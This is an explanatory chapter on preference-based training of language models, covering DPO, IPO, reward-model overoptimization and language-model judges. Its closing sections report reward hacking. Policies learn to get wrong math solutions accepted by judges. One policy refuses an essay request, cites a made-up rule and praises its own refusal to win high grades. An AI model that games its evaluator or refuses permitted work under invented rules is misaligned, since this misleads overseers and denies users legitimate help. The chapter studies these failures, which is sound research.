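The penalties raised the peak and reduced the decline, but both policies still ended below their best. Retraining the reward model on the habits the language model had found did not prevent overoptimization either, and adding penalties to the retrained model still improved the results. A habit can be penalized only after it has spread far enough to notice. For example, the share of counseling replies that opened with "Okay" rose just as it had without penalties until that habit was penalized too.

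## Training on preferences without a separate reward model

The remedies described so far keep the reward model and try to limit the damage from its mistakes. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues proposed a method, DPO, that leaves it out. The argument for DPO is that a reward model uses memory and computation and passes its errors to the policy, and that developers can optimize the same objective without one.

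A separate reward model usually adds only modestly to training time and memory, because generating answers takes most of the time and the critic takes far more memory. Its errors do pass to the policy, as with the counseling replies that opened with "Okay." The claim that direct training optimizes the same objective is a mathematical result, but its conditions are only approximately met in practice. Dropping the reward model also removes its errors only if a policy trained directly on the same labels does not make similar ones, and much of the research since 2023 has found that it does.

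### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

The derivation starts from the usual objective, the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. For a given reward function, the best policy takes the reference policy's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

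To see why this policy is best, substitute it into the objective, which for any policy $\pi$ becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are identical, so no other policy does better than $\pi^*$.

Suppose A and B are the only possible answers about the wine stain, and the reference policy gives each half the time. Their scores are 2.4 and 1.4, and $\beta = 1$. A's weight is $0.5 \times e^{2.4} = 5.51$ and B's is $0.5 \times e^{1.4} = 2.03$. $Z$ is their sum, 7.54, so the best policy gives A 73% of the time.

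For a real language model, $Z$ is the sum over all possible answers that PPO's critic in effect has to approximate. DPO avoids it by reading the formula backward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

In the example, the log ratio is 0.38 for A and −0.62 for B. Adding $\log Z = 2.02$ to each gives back the scores of 2.4 and 1.4.

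The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels:

$$r_A - r_B = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(B\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B\mid x)}.$$

Here that is $0.38 - (-0.62) = 1$, the original margin. The last step replaces $\pi^*$ with the policy under training and puts this margin into the ordinary loss for reward models:

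$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)}\right).$$

The quantity $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the policy's implicit reward for an answer, so DPO still trains a reward model, but that model is the policy itself. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function differs from some implicit reward by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Using this form therefore doesn't limit which preferences between answers to the same prompt can be represented.

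Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Pairs that the implicit rewards put in the wrong order get the most weight in the update. At the start, the policy equals the reference policy, so every implicit reward is zero and each pair has a weight of 0.5. Once the chosen answer's implicit reward is 3 higher than the rejected answer's, the pair's weight is only 0.05. Without this weighting, training could make the language model degenerate.

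### What DPO removes and what it still needs

DPO needs neither a reward model nor a critic, which by the earlier arithmetic halves the memory needed to train a 7B policy. It also trains on a fixed set of stored answers instead of sampling new ones, so a developer can compute the reference policy's probabilities for those answers once, before training begins.

DPO still requires a reference policy and preference pairs, which have all the labeling problems described earlier. It works best when the reference policy could plausibly have written the answers in the pairs. When the pairs come from another model, as in most public datasets, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning the reference policy on the chosen answers.

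Whether DPO and RLHF have the same optimum depends on several assumptions. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show that the two methods have the same best policy even when people's choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, as long as some finite reward function fits the labels best. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove a similar result for any number of preference pairs, provided that the reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions and that training finds the exact optimum. Real preference data often violate the finite-reward condition, since no finite reward fits a unanimous pair best.

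### When one label looks like certainty

When every labeler prefers A to B, the best-fitting reward margin is infinite, as in the earlier three-option example. The optimal policy then never gives answer B, whatever the value of $\beta$, because no KL penalty can offset an infinite margin.

Azar and colleagues point out that small samples often make a preference look unanimous when it isn't. Most preference pairs have only one label, so they always look unanimous. Even with three labelers, if 80% of people prefer A, all three will choose A about half the time.

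Return to the two possible answers, each with a reference probability of one half, and suppose the dataset has one label, in favor of A. If the policy gives A with probability $q$, the DPO loss is

$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

With $\beta = 1$, the loss falls from 0.69 at $q = 0.5$ to 0.11 at $q = 0.9$ and 0.01 at $q = 0.99$. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is still 0.59 at $q = 0.9$ and 0.49 at $q = 0.99$. In both cases the loss reaches zero only at $q = 1$, so $\beta$ affects how quickly training approaches certainty but does not change that endpoint.

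In theory, a separate reward model gives the same result, but in practice developers stop training it long before its margins become infinite. Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting is crucial to RLHF, because the KL penalty can still constrain the policy when the reward is finite. If training stops when the reward model's margin is 1, the best policy in this example gives A with probability $\sigma(1/\beta)$, which again depends on $\beta$. DPO loses that protection because it skips the reward model.

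Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), gives every pair a finite target. Let $h$ be the gap between the two log ratios in the DPO loss, before multiplying by $\beta$. IPO minimizes

$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2,$$

so the loss rises again if training pushes the gap past $1/(2\beta)$. The table shows how often the best policy gives A after the single label.

| $\beta$ | DPO trained to its optimum | Reward model stopped at a margin of 1 | IPO |
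|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | over 99.9% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 88% | 73% |
| 1 | 100% | 73% | 62% |
| 10 | 100% | 52% | 51% |

IPO also limits how much a near-certain preference can count compared with a moderate one. If 73% of labelers prefer A, IPO's best-fitting gap is $(0.73 - 0.27)/(2\beta) = 0.23/\beta$, a little under half the gap for a unanimous pair. DPO's best-fitting gap is about $1/\beta$ at 73% and infinite at 100%.

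The middle column would also describe DPO if a developer stopped training when the implicit margin reached 1, so in this example early stopping could do everything a separate reward model does. This only helps in practice if developers using DPO can tell when to stop. Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on problems with three or four possible answers. Under a strong penalty, IPO stayed close to the reference policy on these problems, while DPO did not.

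### Answers that no label mentions

A finite target does not determine the probabilities of answers outside the dataset, because the DPO and IPO losses depend on the ratio between the probabilities of two labeled answers, and many policies share the same ratio.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with two labelers who disagree, one choosing answer A and the other B. Answer C, which neither labeler saw, advises using hot water and a dryer.

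| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.69 |
| Another policy | 5% | 5% | 90% | 0.69 |

The labels give no reason to prefer the reference policy to one that usually ruins the shirt. A separate reward model would have no labels for C either, and might score it too high. But PPO sometimes samples C during training, and whenever it does, the KL penalty counts against any increase in C's probability. DPO never samples C, so its loss doesn't measure that increase.

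*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses a related example to prove that DPO can reach policies that PPO cannot. The reference policy gives A and B half the time each and never gives C, and the only preference label ranks A above B. The DPO loss is zero whenever the policy stops giving B, so a policy that gives A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time fits the label as well as one that always gives A. PPO rules out the policy that gives C because any use of C would make the KL divergence from the reference policy infinite.

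The proof requires C to have a reference probability of exactly zero, which language models do not assign. If C had a tiny positive probability, a reward model could fit the same label while giving C an enormous score, and PPO could then reach the same bad policy. The theorem is therefore more about what the loss permits than about language models, and experiments are needed to determine which of the permitted policies training produces.

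In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight possible answers, Xu and colleagues found that DPO raised the probability of one unlabeled answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The separately trained reward model also overrated unlabeled answers, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favoring them. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues reported a simpler test with a small recurrent network and one preference pair. DPO, IPO and a third method, SLiC, all lowered the probability of both labeled sequences and moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair, even though IPO has a finite target.

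### DPO against PPO on language models

Xu and colleagues also compared the methods on Llama 2 7B, using Anthropic's 170,000 comparisons of assistant replies. They scored the results with a reward model that was not used in training. The fine-tuned model averaged 0.532, DPO 0.611 and PPO 0.718. GPT-4 rated PPO's answer better than DPO's in 42% of comparisons and worse in 30%, and the rest were ties.

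A second dataset, SafeRLHF, has separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The researchers marked the more helpful answer as preferred when both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. The table shows how the data and the starting model affected the results.

| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO, after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
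| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Four rounds of DPO on new answers | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO, after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers | 99.6% | 4.47 |

DPO did much better when the starting policy had been trained on answers like those in the pairs, which supports the original advice to fine-tune on the chosen answers first. Removing pairs in which both answers were safe made the policy safer but much less helpful, since those pairs held the clearest information about helpfulness. PPO did well without either adjustment. Four rounds of DPO produced a policy that was as safe as PPO's but much less helpful. A learned reward model labeled the new answers used in those rounds, so this result isn't evidence of what DPO can do without one.

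PPO's lead over DPO depended partly on careful tuning. On introductory programming problems, PPO with batches of 64 examples cut a 34B model's success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalizing the advantages (how far each reward exceeds the expected one), using larger batches and gradually updating the reference policy raised the success rate to 44.4%. Comparing DPO with badly tuned PPO can therefore make DPO look better than it is. But on the dialogue data, even untuned PPO scored 0.706, well ahead of DPO.

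The gap between PPO and DPO was largest on CodeContest, a set of competitive programming problems. PPO raised the share of problems solved from 15.2% to 22.4%, while DPO solved none and produced many meaningless snippets. PPO's reward came from running test cases, so this result compares the algorithms but is not evidence for or against learned reward models.

### Overoptimization within one epoch

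DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but its policies still get worse with too much training. Rafailov and colleagues measured this decline in 2024 on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters. They trained each size for one epoch with DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of $\beta$, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

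Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference policy. When $\beta$ was small and the policy could move freely, most 6.9B runs peaked after a quarter of the data and declined over the rest. Every pair was still new to the policy during the decline, so repeated labels cannot explain it, and the usual advice to train a reward model for one epoch would not have prevented it.

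The 1B model began to decline almost immediately, while the 6.9B model held up better. IPO moved less far from the reference policy than DPO at the same $\beta$, and with the largest model it showed little or no decline. IPO's developers had not run this test on language models, and the result supports their case for a finite target. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fit the win rates well, though a simple quadratic in the same distance fit them about as well.

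Answer length was again part of the problem. Implicit rewards correlated more strongly with length in smaller models and in models held close to the reference policy. Correcting for length changed when the 2.8B model overoptimized but did not prevent it.

In these experiments, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit rewards had a clear relationship with the win rate within each model size. Developers using DPO therefore have to generate answers and judge them to find the best checkpoint, which brings back some of the work that DPO avoids. A reward model's held-out accuracy is also an imperfect guide to policy quality, but a developer who has trained one can try several KL penalties or stopping points without fitting the labels again.

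During DPO, a fall in the probability of the chosen answers is a poor sign that training is failing. It often drops along with the probability of the rejected answers. Rafailov and colleagues explain that this is expected if the reference policy was already trained on the chosen answers, because moving away from that policy in any direction tends to make them less likely. Win rates improved during the early part of this drop and worsened only later.

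### Implicit and explicit rewards from the same data

Because a DPO policy defines a reward for every answer, researchers can test it as a reward model. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both explicit and implicit reward models from each of six language models with 1B to 8B parameters. The explicit reward models had the usual single-output layer. The researchers used the same preference pairs and loss for both kinds, and repeated each run with three seeds.

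| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Same kind as in training | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (math) | Same kind as in training | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Math in a different form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

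The implicit models lost most where the wording changed but the task did not. Razin and colleagues explain this by working out how training on one pair changes the score of a new answer. To keep the mathematics manageable, they freeze the network below the last layer. For an explicit model, the change is proportional to

$$h_{\text{new}}\cdot\left(h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}}\right),$$

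where each $h$ is the list of internal numbers that represents a prompt and answer. The new score rises if the new answer's representation lies closer to the chosen answer's. "Dab the mark" should have a representation much like that of "Blot the stain," so preferring one also raises the score of the other.

For an implicit model, the change in reward also depends on the exact tokens. Making "Blot" more likely as the first word of an answer leaves less probability for every other word in that position, including "Dab." A pair that favors one wording can therefore lower the reward of another with the same meaning. Razin and colleagues prove that, if answers are one token long and the lower layers stay frozen, an implicit model remains at 50% accuracy on tokens it has not trained on, whereas an explicit model can do much better.

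The researchers confirmed the effect without freezing any part of the models. They wrote four answers that agree with a statement and four that disagree, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer the ones that agree. Both had 100% accuracy on the original answers. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed at 100%, but the implicit models fell to about 2%, so they nearly always preferred the wrong answer.

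The ten-point gap on ordinary chat pairs fits the same explanation because new answers in a familiar dataset mostly express familiar kinds of content in different words. But the implicit models were also ten points better on math and code after training on chat, so explicit reward models are not always more accurate. The researchers leave the reason for this result open. The explicit models also separated answers by wider margins relative to the spread of their scores, which gives reinforcement learning a clearer signal.

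### When two stages beat one

The results so far either compare different algorithms or measure only rankings. Swamy and colleagues isolated the reward model's contribution by using the DPO loss for every policy. Offline DPO trained on the human preference pairs. For online DPO, they first trained a separate reward model on those same pairs, starting from the same fine-tuned Pythia model. The policy then wrote 25 summaries per prompt, and they used the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries as a new preference pair.

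A reward model cannot add information about what people want, because it learns only from the original labels. Online DPO nevertheless clearly beat offline DPO with GPT-4o as the judge, and the difference in win rate stayed at about 10 to 12 points as the researchers varied the amount of preference data. Running online DPO on a policy already trained with offline DPO improved it further, again without new human labels.

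Swamy and colleagues tried to rule out simpler explanations for online DPO's advantage over offline DPO. Both versions took the same number of updates and used the same KL penalty, so neither factor could account for the difference. Adding prompts from another dataset nearly tripled the number of generated pairs but hardly helped, so the amount of data was not the reason. When all the original answers came from the fine-tuned model, online DPO starting from that model only roughly matched offline DPO. But running online DPO on the offline DPO policy still improved it, which counts against the idea that the advantage comes from reward models making better use of varied data.

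In experiments on summarization, ordinary reward models predicted held-out preferences better than implicit ones and chose better summaries from a set of samples. One proposed explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that do well by that rule, while offline DPO has to search among all policies at once.

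If this account is right, the advantage should disappear when writing is no harder than judging. Researchers tested this in two experiments. In one, the task was to write a two-word summary, and the second stage added at most about one percentage point. The other replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary. Judging by ROUGE-L requires knowing the reference summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online DPO gave no improvement in this experiment.

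Razin and colleagues challenge part of this explanation. They trained models to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but believed to be hard to find. The implicit reward model picked the valid route in 99.3% of held-out pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit one, but it never produced a valid route when used as a policy. An implicit reward model can evidently learn to recognize correct responses without learning to generate them, so the difficulty of generation does not explain why its rankings are usually worse.

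The two accounts are compatible if they explain different results. Sensitivity to wording may explain why implicit rewards rank answers less accurately, while the difficulty of writing answers may explain why offline policies perform worse, a possibility that Razin and colleagues accept. The evidence for the second explanation comes from one summarization dataset. That explanation also predicts that two-stage training will have a larger advantage on longer tasks that require planning, a prediction Swamy and colleagues have not yet tested.

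### Versions of DPO with guarantees

Theoretical work has focused on coverage, which is how well the labeled answers represent the answers a policy might write. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, distinguish global coverage, which applies to the answers of every possible policy, from partial coverage, which applies only to those of the best policy. They credit Song and colleagues with proving that offline methods such as DPO need global coverage to guarantee finding the best policy, whereas online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage. No dataset of ordinary size provides global coverage of what a language model could write.

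Some variants of DPO work with partial coverage by penalizing uncertain answers. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier variants. One replaces the KL penalty with a stricter measure of distance, and the other adds ordinary fine-tuning to the DPO loss. The guarantees for these two variants require knowing how likely each answer was under the model that wrote it, or having a policy that the data cover well. Developers often have neither, because public datasets such as UltraFeedback include answers from proprietary models whose probabilities they cannot obtain.

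Barla and colleagues' method, PEPO, avoids this requirement by training several policies on separate parts of the preference data. Each policy is a LoRA adapter on the same model, trained with a slightly more cautious version of the DPO loss. To answer a prompt, PEPO gives each possible answer the lowest probability that any of the policies assigns to it and rescales the results. The table leaves out a correction that puts the policies on a common scale.

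| Answer | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Lowest | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blot, salt and rinse | 30% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 67% |
| Hot water and a dryer | 60% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 11% |
| Soak in club soda | 10% | 40% | 55% | 10% | 22% |

Policy 1 strongly favors the bad advice, but the other two do not, so the combined policy rarely gives it. Worst-case scoring with an ensemble of reward models uses the same idea, and both methods are vulnerable if every member makes the same mistake.

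Calculating PEPO's combined probabilities for every possible answer would take too much computation. Instead, one policy proposes an answer, and PEPO accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any policy gives that answer, divided by the proposing policy's own. In the example, this accepts 45% of proposals. PEPO rejects more proposals when the policies agree less, so although it avoids the computation a reward model needs during training, it can need more each time someone uses it. A faster version approximates this by applying the rule to one token at a time.

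The guarantee covers problems with a finite list of prompts and answers, each treated separately, and does not extend to neural networks. In experiments, PEPO improved on DPO for three models with 7B or 8B parameters and one with 34B.

### Online versions bring the reward model back

The other response to poor coverage is to label the policy's own answers, as developers do when they retrain a reward model. Iterative DPO repeatedly generates answers, labels pairs of them and trains on those pairs. To avoid waiting for human labels, iterative methods usually use a reward model or a language-model judge. Swamy and colleagues' online DPO and the four-round version that Xu and colleagues tested both used a learned reward model.

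Iterative DPO still needs no critic, and the reward model only has to rank answers, so the arbitrary zero point of its scores doesn't matter. But the policy again has to generate answers during training, 25 per prompt in Swamy and colleagues' experiments, and answers that the reward model overrates become chosen answers in the next round.

More rounds of iterative DPO do not always help. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, ran three rounds with a 3B Llama policy on Anthropic's helpfulness data. They used a 13B reward model to label the new pairs and flipped 10% of the labels to imitate noise. With ordinary iterative DPO, quality peaked in the second round and fell in the third.

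They attribute the fall to the reference policy. Each round normally uses the previous round's policy as its reference, so if one policy learns from wrong labels, the next is trained to stay close to it. Wolf and colleagues saw a similar problem in iterated RLHF when each round continued from the last round's policy. Fu and Xue instead built the reference by taking a weighted average of the parameters of all the policies so far, and they learned the weights from preference pairs. After three rounds, a language-model judge preferred the resulting policy's answers to the fine-tuned model's 68.4% of the time on helpfulness prompts and 58.7% of the time on prompts from UltraFeedback. The reward model that labeled the pairs had more than four times as many parameters as the policy.

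## Language-model judges and automatic checks as the source of reward

Online DPO brings a reward model back because something has to rank the policy's new answers. A general language model can rank them from written instructions instead, and for some tasks a program can check the result. Neither has to be trained on people's choices, unlike a scalar reward model, which maps an answer straight to a score. A language-model judge takes more compute per answer than a scalar reward model. A program takes little compute and has no labels to overfit, but it covers only tasks with checkable results.

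### From an answer to a number

A judge's prompt contains the question, the policy's answer and grading instructions. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asked judges whether the solution to a school math problem ended in the right answer. The reward was the difference between the judge's scores for the tokens "Yes" and "No," rescaled and passed through the logistic function, so it moved closer to 1 as the score for "Yes" increased relative to the score for "No."

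Other judges give grades. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a scale from 0 to 9 and took the average grade, weighted by the probability $p(x)$ that the judge assigned to each grade $x$:

$$s = \sum_{x=0}^{9} x\,p(x).$$

If the judge gives the salt-and-cold-water answer a 6 with probability 0.2, a 7 with probability 0.5 and an 8 with probability 0.3, the reward is their weighted average, 7.1. Whole-number grades would produce many ties, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that all score the same.

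A judge can also compare answers two at a time. An answer's reward is then the share of the other answers in its group that it beats, so winning five of seven comparisons earns 0.71. Grading eight answers takes eight judgments, but comparing every pair takes 28, and each comparison requires reading two answers. Liu and colleagues found that, on the same hardware, training with comparisons took roughly six times as long as training with grades.

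A rubric splits the judgment into criteria. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), one call to the judge marks each criterion $k$ as met ($s_k = 1$) or not ($s_k = 0$), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Suppose the rubric for the wine question gives 3 points for usable steps, 2 for avoiding heat and 1 for explaining why the method works. The salt-and-cold-water answer earns 5/6, or 0.83. The long answer that recommends hot water and a dryer earns 3/6, or 0.50, regardless of its length. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes a version that asks about one criterion at a time, which takes more calls to the judge.

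A program usually compares the final answer with a known one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the common form as a reward for correctness plus a reward for following a format, such as putting the answer in a box so that the program can find it. If each is worth one point, a correct boxed answer earns 2 and a wrong boxed answer earns 1.

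### Training a judge to reason first

*RM-R1* turns an ordinary language model into a judge that reasons in text before it chooses between two answers. The judge first classifies the prompt. For a chat prompt, it writes a weighted rubric and applies it to both answers. For a math or code prompt, it solves the problem itself and compares the answers with its solution.

The first training stage teaches the model to imitate good judgments. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write the reasoning for about 9,000 preference pairs. Claude picked the wrong answer in about a quarter of them, so for those pairs the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 the correct choice and had it rewrite the reasoning. The second stage trains the model with GRPO on about 64,000 pairs, with a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't.

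The table compares two 32B versions with the best scalar model in the study. RM-Bench tests whether a model can detect small differences in content despite differences in style. RMB covers 49 kinds of everyday use.

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, scalar, 70B | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 78.8 |
| Qwen 32B trained to give only the verdict | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 | 77.4 |
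| RM-R1 from the same Qwen model | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |
| RM-R1 from a Qwen model already trained to reason | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 81.5 |

The scalar model leads on RewardBench, and most of RM-R1's advantage comes from RM-Bench. On the hardest RM-Bench items, the scalar model scored 44.8%, below chance, while the best RM-R1 model scored 76.7%. Comparing the models in the second and third rows is the fairest test of reasoning, because they share a starting model and training data. Reasoning added 0.5 points on RewardBench, 3.7 on RM-Bench and 7.1 on RMB.

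RM-R1 still depends on preference labels, and a judge can learn shortcuts from labelled data. In about 30% of one public dataset, every rejected answer contained a formatting marker that no chosen answer had. The researchers removed that part of the data because a judge could have learned to look for the marker.

Training can also be unstable. A 14B model's reward rose smoothly during reinforcement learning when the researchers included the imitation stage, but dropped sharply near the end when they skipped it. They suggest the drop may reflect overfitting.

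### What a judgment costs

The compute a reasoning judge needs depends largely on how much text it generates. Liu and colleagues trained 8B judges to reason at three lengths and measured their agreement with gpt-oss-120b, the larger model that supplied the training labels.

| Reasoning effort | Average tokens of reasoning | Agreement with the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
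| High | 982 | 89.3 |

By the earlier rule of $2P$ operations per token, a judge that reads a 500-token answer and writes 982 tokens about it uses three times as many operations as one that only reads the answer. The delay more than triples, because a model writes tokens more slowly than it reads them. Liu and colleagues gave the judge 32 GPUs, as many as they used to train the policy. A run of 1,200 steps lasted about 120 hours, so judging used about 3,800 GPU-hours.

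Training the reasoning judges also took a lot of compute. By the researchers' timings, a reasoning judge took about 800 to 1,500 GPU-hours to train, mostly for reinforcement learning, compared with roughly 80 to 160 for a judge that graded without reasoning.

*RM-R1* argues that developers can avoid most of the delay by having the policy start the next batch while the judge scores the current one. Each round then takes only as long as the slower task, so if both take 40 seconds, a round takes 40 seconds instead of 80. But the judge does as much computation as before, both models need GPUs at the same time, and the policy writes each batch before it has learned from the last one. The saving is also small if judging takes much longer than writing.

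In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Baidu trained models to answer open-ended questions with more correct facts and fewer errors. FActScore, an established method, is slow because it splits each answer into separate claims and looks up evidence for every one. The Baidu team did the lookups once, before reinforcement learning. For each question, they sampled eight answers from the starting model, checked the claims against Wikipedia and saved the supported ones as a checklist.

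They also trained three graders. One extracts the claims from a new answer, one compares the answer with the checklist, and one estimates whether each claim is true. If an answer states 6 of 10 checklist facts correctly, contradicts 1 and omits 3, it scores 0.60 for recall and 6/7, or 0.86, for precision. The main reward weights recall and precision at one quarter each and the average truth estimate at one half.

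| Time per training step | With trained graders | With FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| Writing answers | 35 s | 35 s |
| Computing rewards | 127 s | 1,056 s |
| Everything else | 50 s | 50 s |
| Total | 212 s | 1,141 s |

The graders computed rewards 8.3 times faster and made the whole step 5.4 times faster. Preparing them took about 20 hours, which the time saved makes up for after 78 steps. Computing rewards still took 60% of each step. Scoring one batch while the policy generates the next would save at most 35 seconds, the time spent on generation.

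The graders are imperfect. The truth estimator was right about 82% to 83% of the time on test sets with equal numbers of true and false claims. Each part of the reward had a weakness when used alone. Training with the truth estimate alone raised precision on one benchmark from 0.44 to 0.72 but lowered recall from 0.66 to 0.37, because a policy can avoid false claims by making fewer claims.

### Order effects and repeated runs

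A scalar reward model scores each answer separately and gives the same answer the same score every time, but a judge that compares two answers may favor whichever comes first. When Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to compare finished models, they ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results, which doubles the cost.

Repeated judgments can also differ if the judge samples its reasoning at random, as Liu and colleagues' judges did. Averaging the possible grades, weighted by their probabilities, removes some of this variation, but different reasoning can still lead to different probabilities.

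Repeated training runs can differ even more. Wang measured how many steps it took for a judge's rate of accepting wrong answers to rise halfway from its starting level to 100%. With the same 7B judge and 1.5B policy, this took 51, 88 and 90 steps in three runs and did not happen within 150 steps in a fourth. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against.

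### Policies that learn to fool the judge

Wang trained small Qwen policies with GRPO using rewards from eight prompted judges, in 12 combinations of policy and judge. The judges saw the problem and the policy's solution but not the correct answer. The table shows results for the 1.5B policy on 200 held-out problems, before and after 150 training steps.

| Source of reward | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
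|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B judge | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5 3B judge | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B judge | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Llama 3.2 3B judge | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% |
| Program with the correct answers | | 61% → 65% |

Average accuracy did not rise by more than four points in any combination, although the judges' acceptance rate rose wherever Wang recorded it. In a larger test of 500 problems, rewarding correct answers raised the 1.5B policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the training method could work with a better reward. Even rewarding correct answers produced no clear gain for the 0.5B policy, so its lack of improvement was not specific to the judges. But training with a weak 1B judge reduced that policy's accuracy from 33% to 2%, while the judge accepted all its answers.

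The policies mostly produced fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes. In one, the policy correctly found that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted the solution. Larger judges in the same family accepted wrong solutions less often, but 7B to 8B judges from different families varied widely, so size alone is a poor predictor of a judge's reliability. These were small models trained without a KL penalty, and stronger judges should catch simple addition errors.

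Liu and colleagues tested tasks whose answers no program could check. They trained judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b's grades, then used gpt-oss-120b to evaluate the policies. Judges that graded without reasoning closely resemble scalar reward models and failed in the same way. At every judge size from 1.7B to 14B, the judge's grades approached the maximum while gpt-oss-120b's grades eventually fell. Larger judges only delayed the decline, and neither a KL penalty nor a rubric written by gpt-oss-120b prevented it.

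When policies were trained with reasoning judges, gpt-oss-120b's grades kept rising, but the best-scoring policy had stopped answering the questions. Asked for an essay on personal habits, it refused, cited a made-up rule against such essays, and added a note praising the refusal. The researchers inspected more than 100 outputs and found this strategy in all of them. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to warn against the strategy did not help. The policy, an 8B Llama model, also scored 89.6% on the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares answers with those of a baseline model.

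Ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal this problem. The 4B reasoning judge used to train that policy agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly less often than a 14B judge without reasoning did (85.9 against 87.8), yet the policy trained with it received far higher grades from gpt-oss-120b. Those grades were misleading, so a stronger judge is not a safe substitute for having people read some of the answers.

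Exploitation is sometimes less severe. *SeekJudge* (2026) compared judges for agents that operate computer programs, using tasks where a rule-based test could also check whether each attempt succeeded. Over 75 training steps, the success rate according to the judge rose by 4.2, 25.0 or 2.9 points more than the tested rate, depending on the judge. The judge with the 2.9-point difference initially gave a success rate 16.9 points below the tested one, so it must have rejected many successful attempts.

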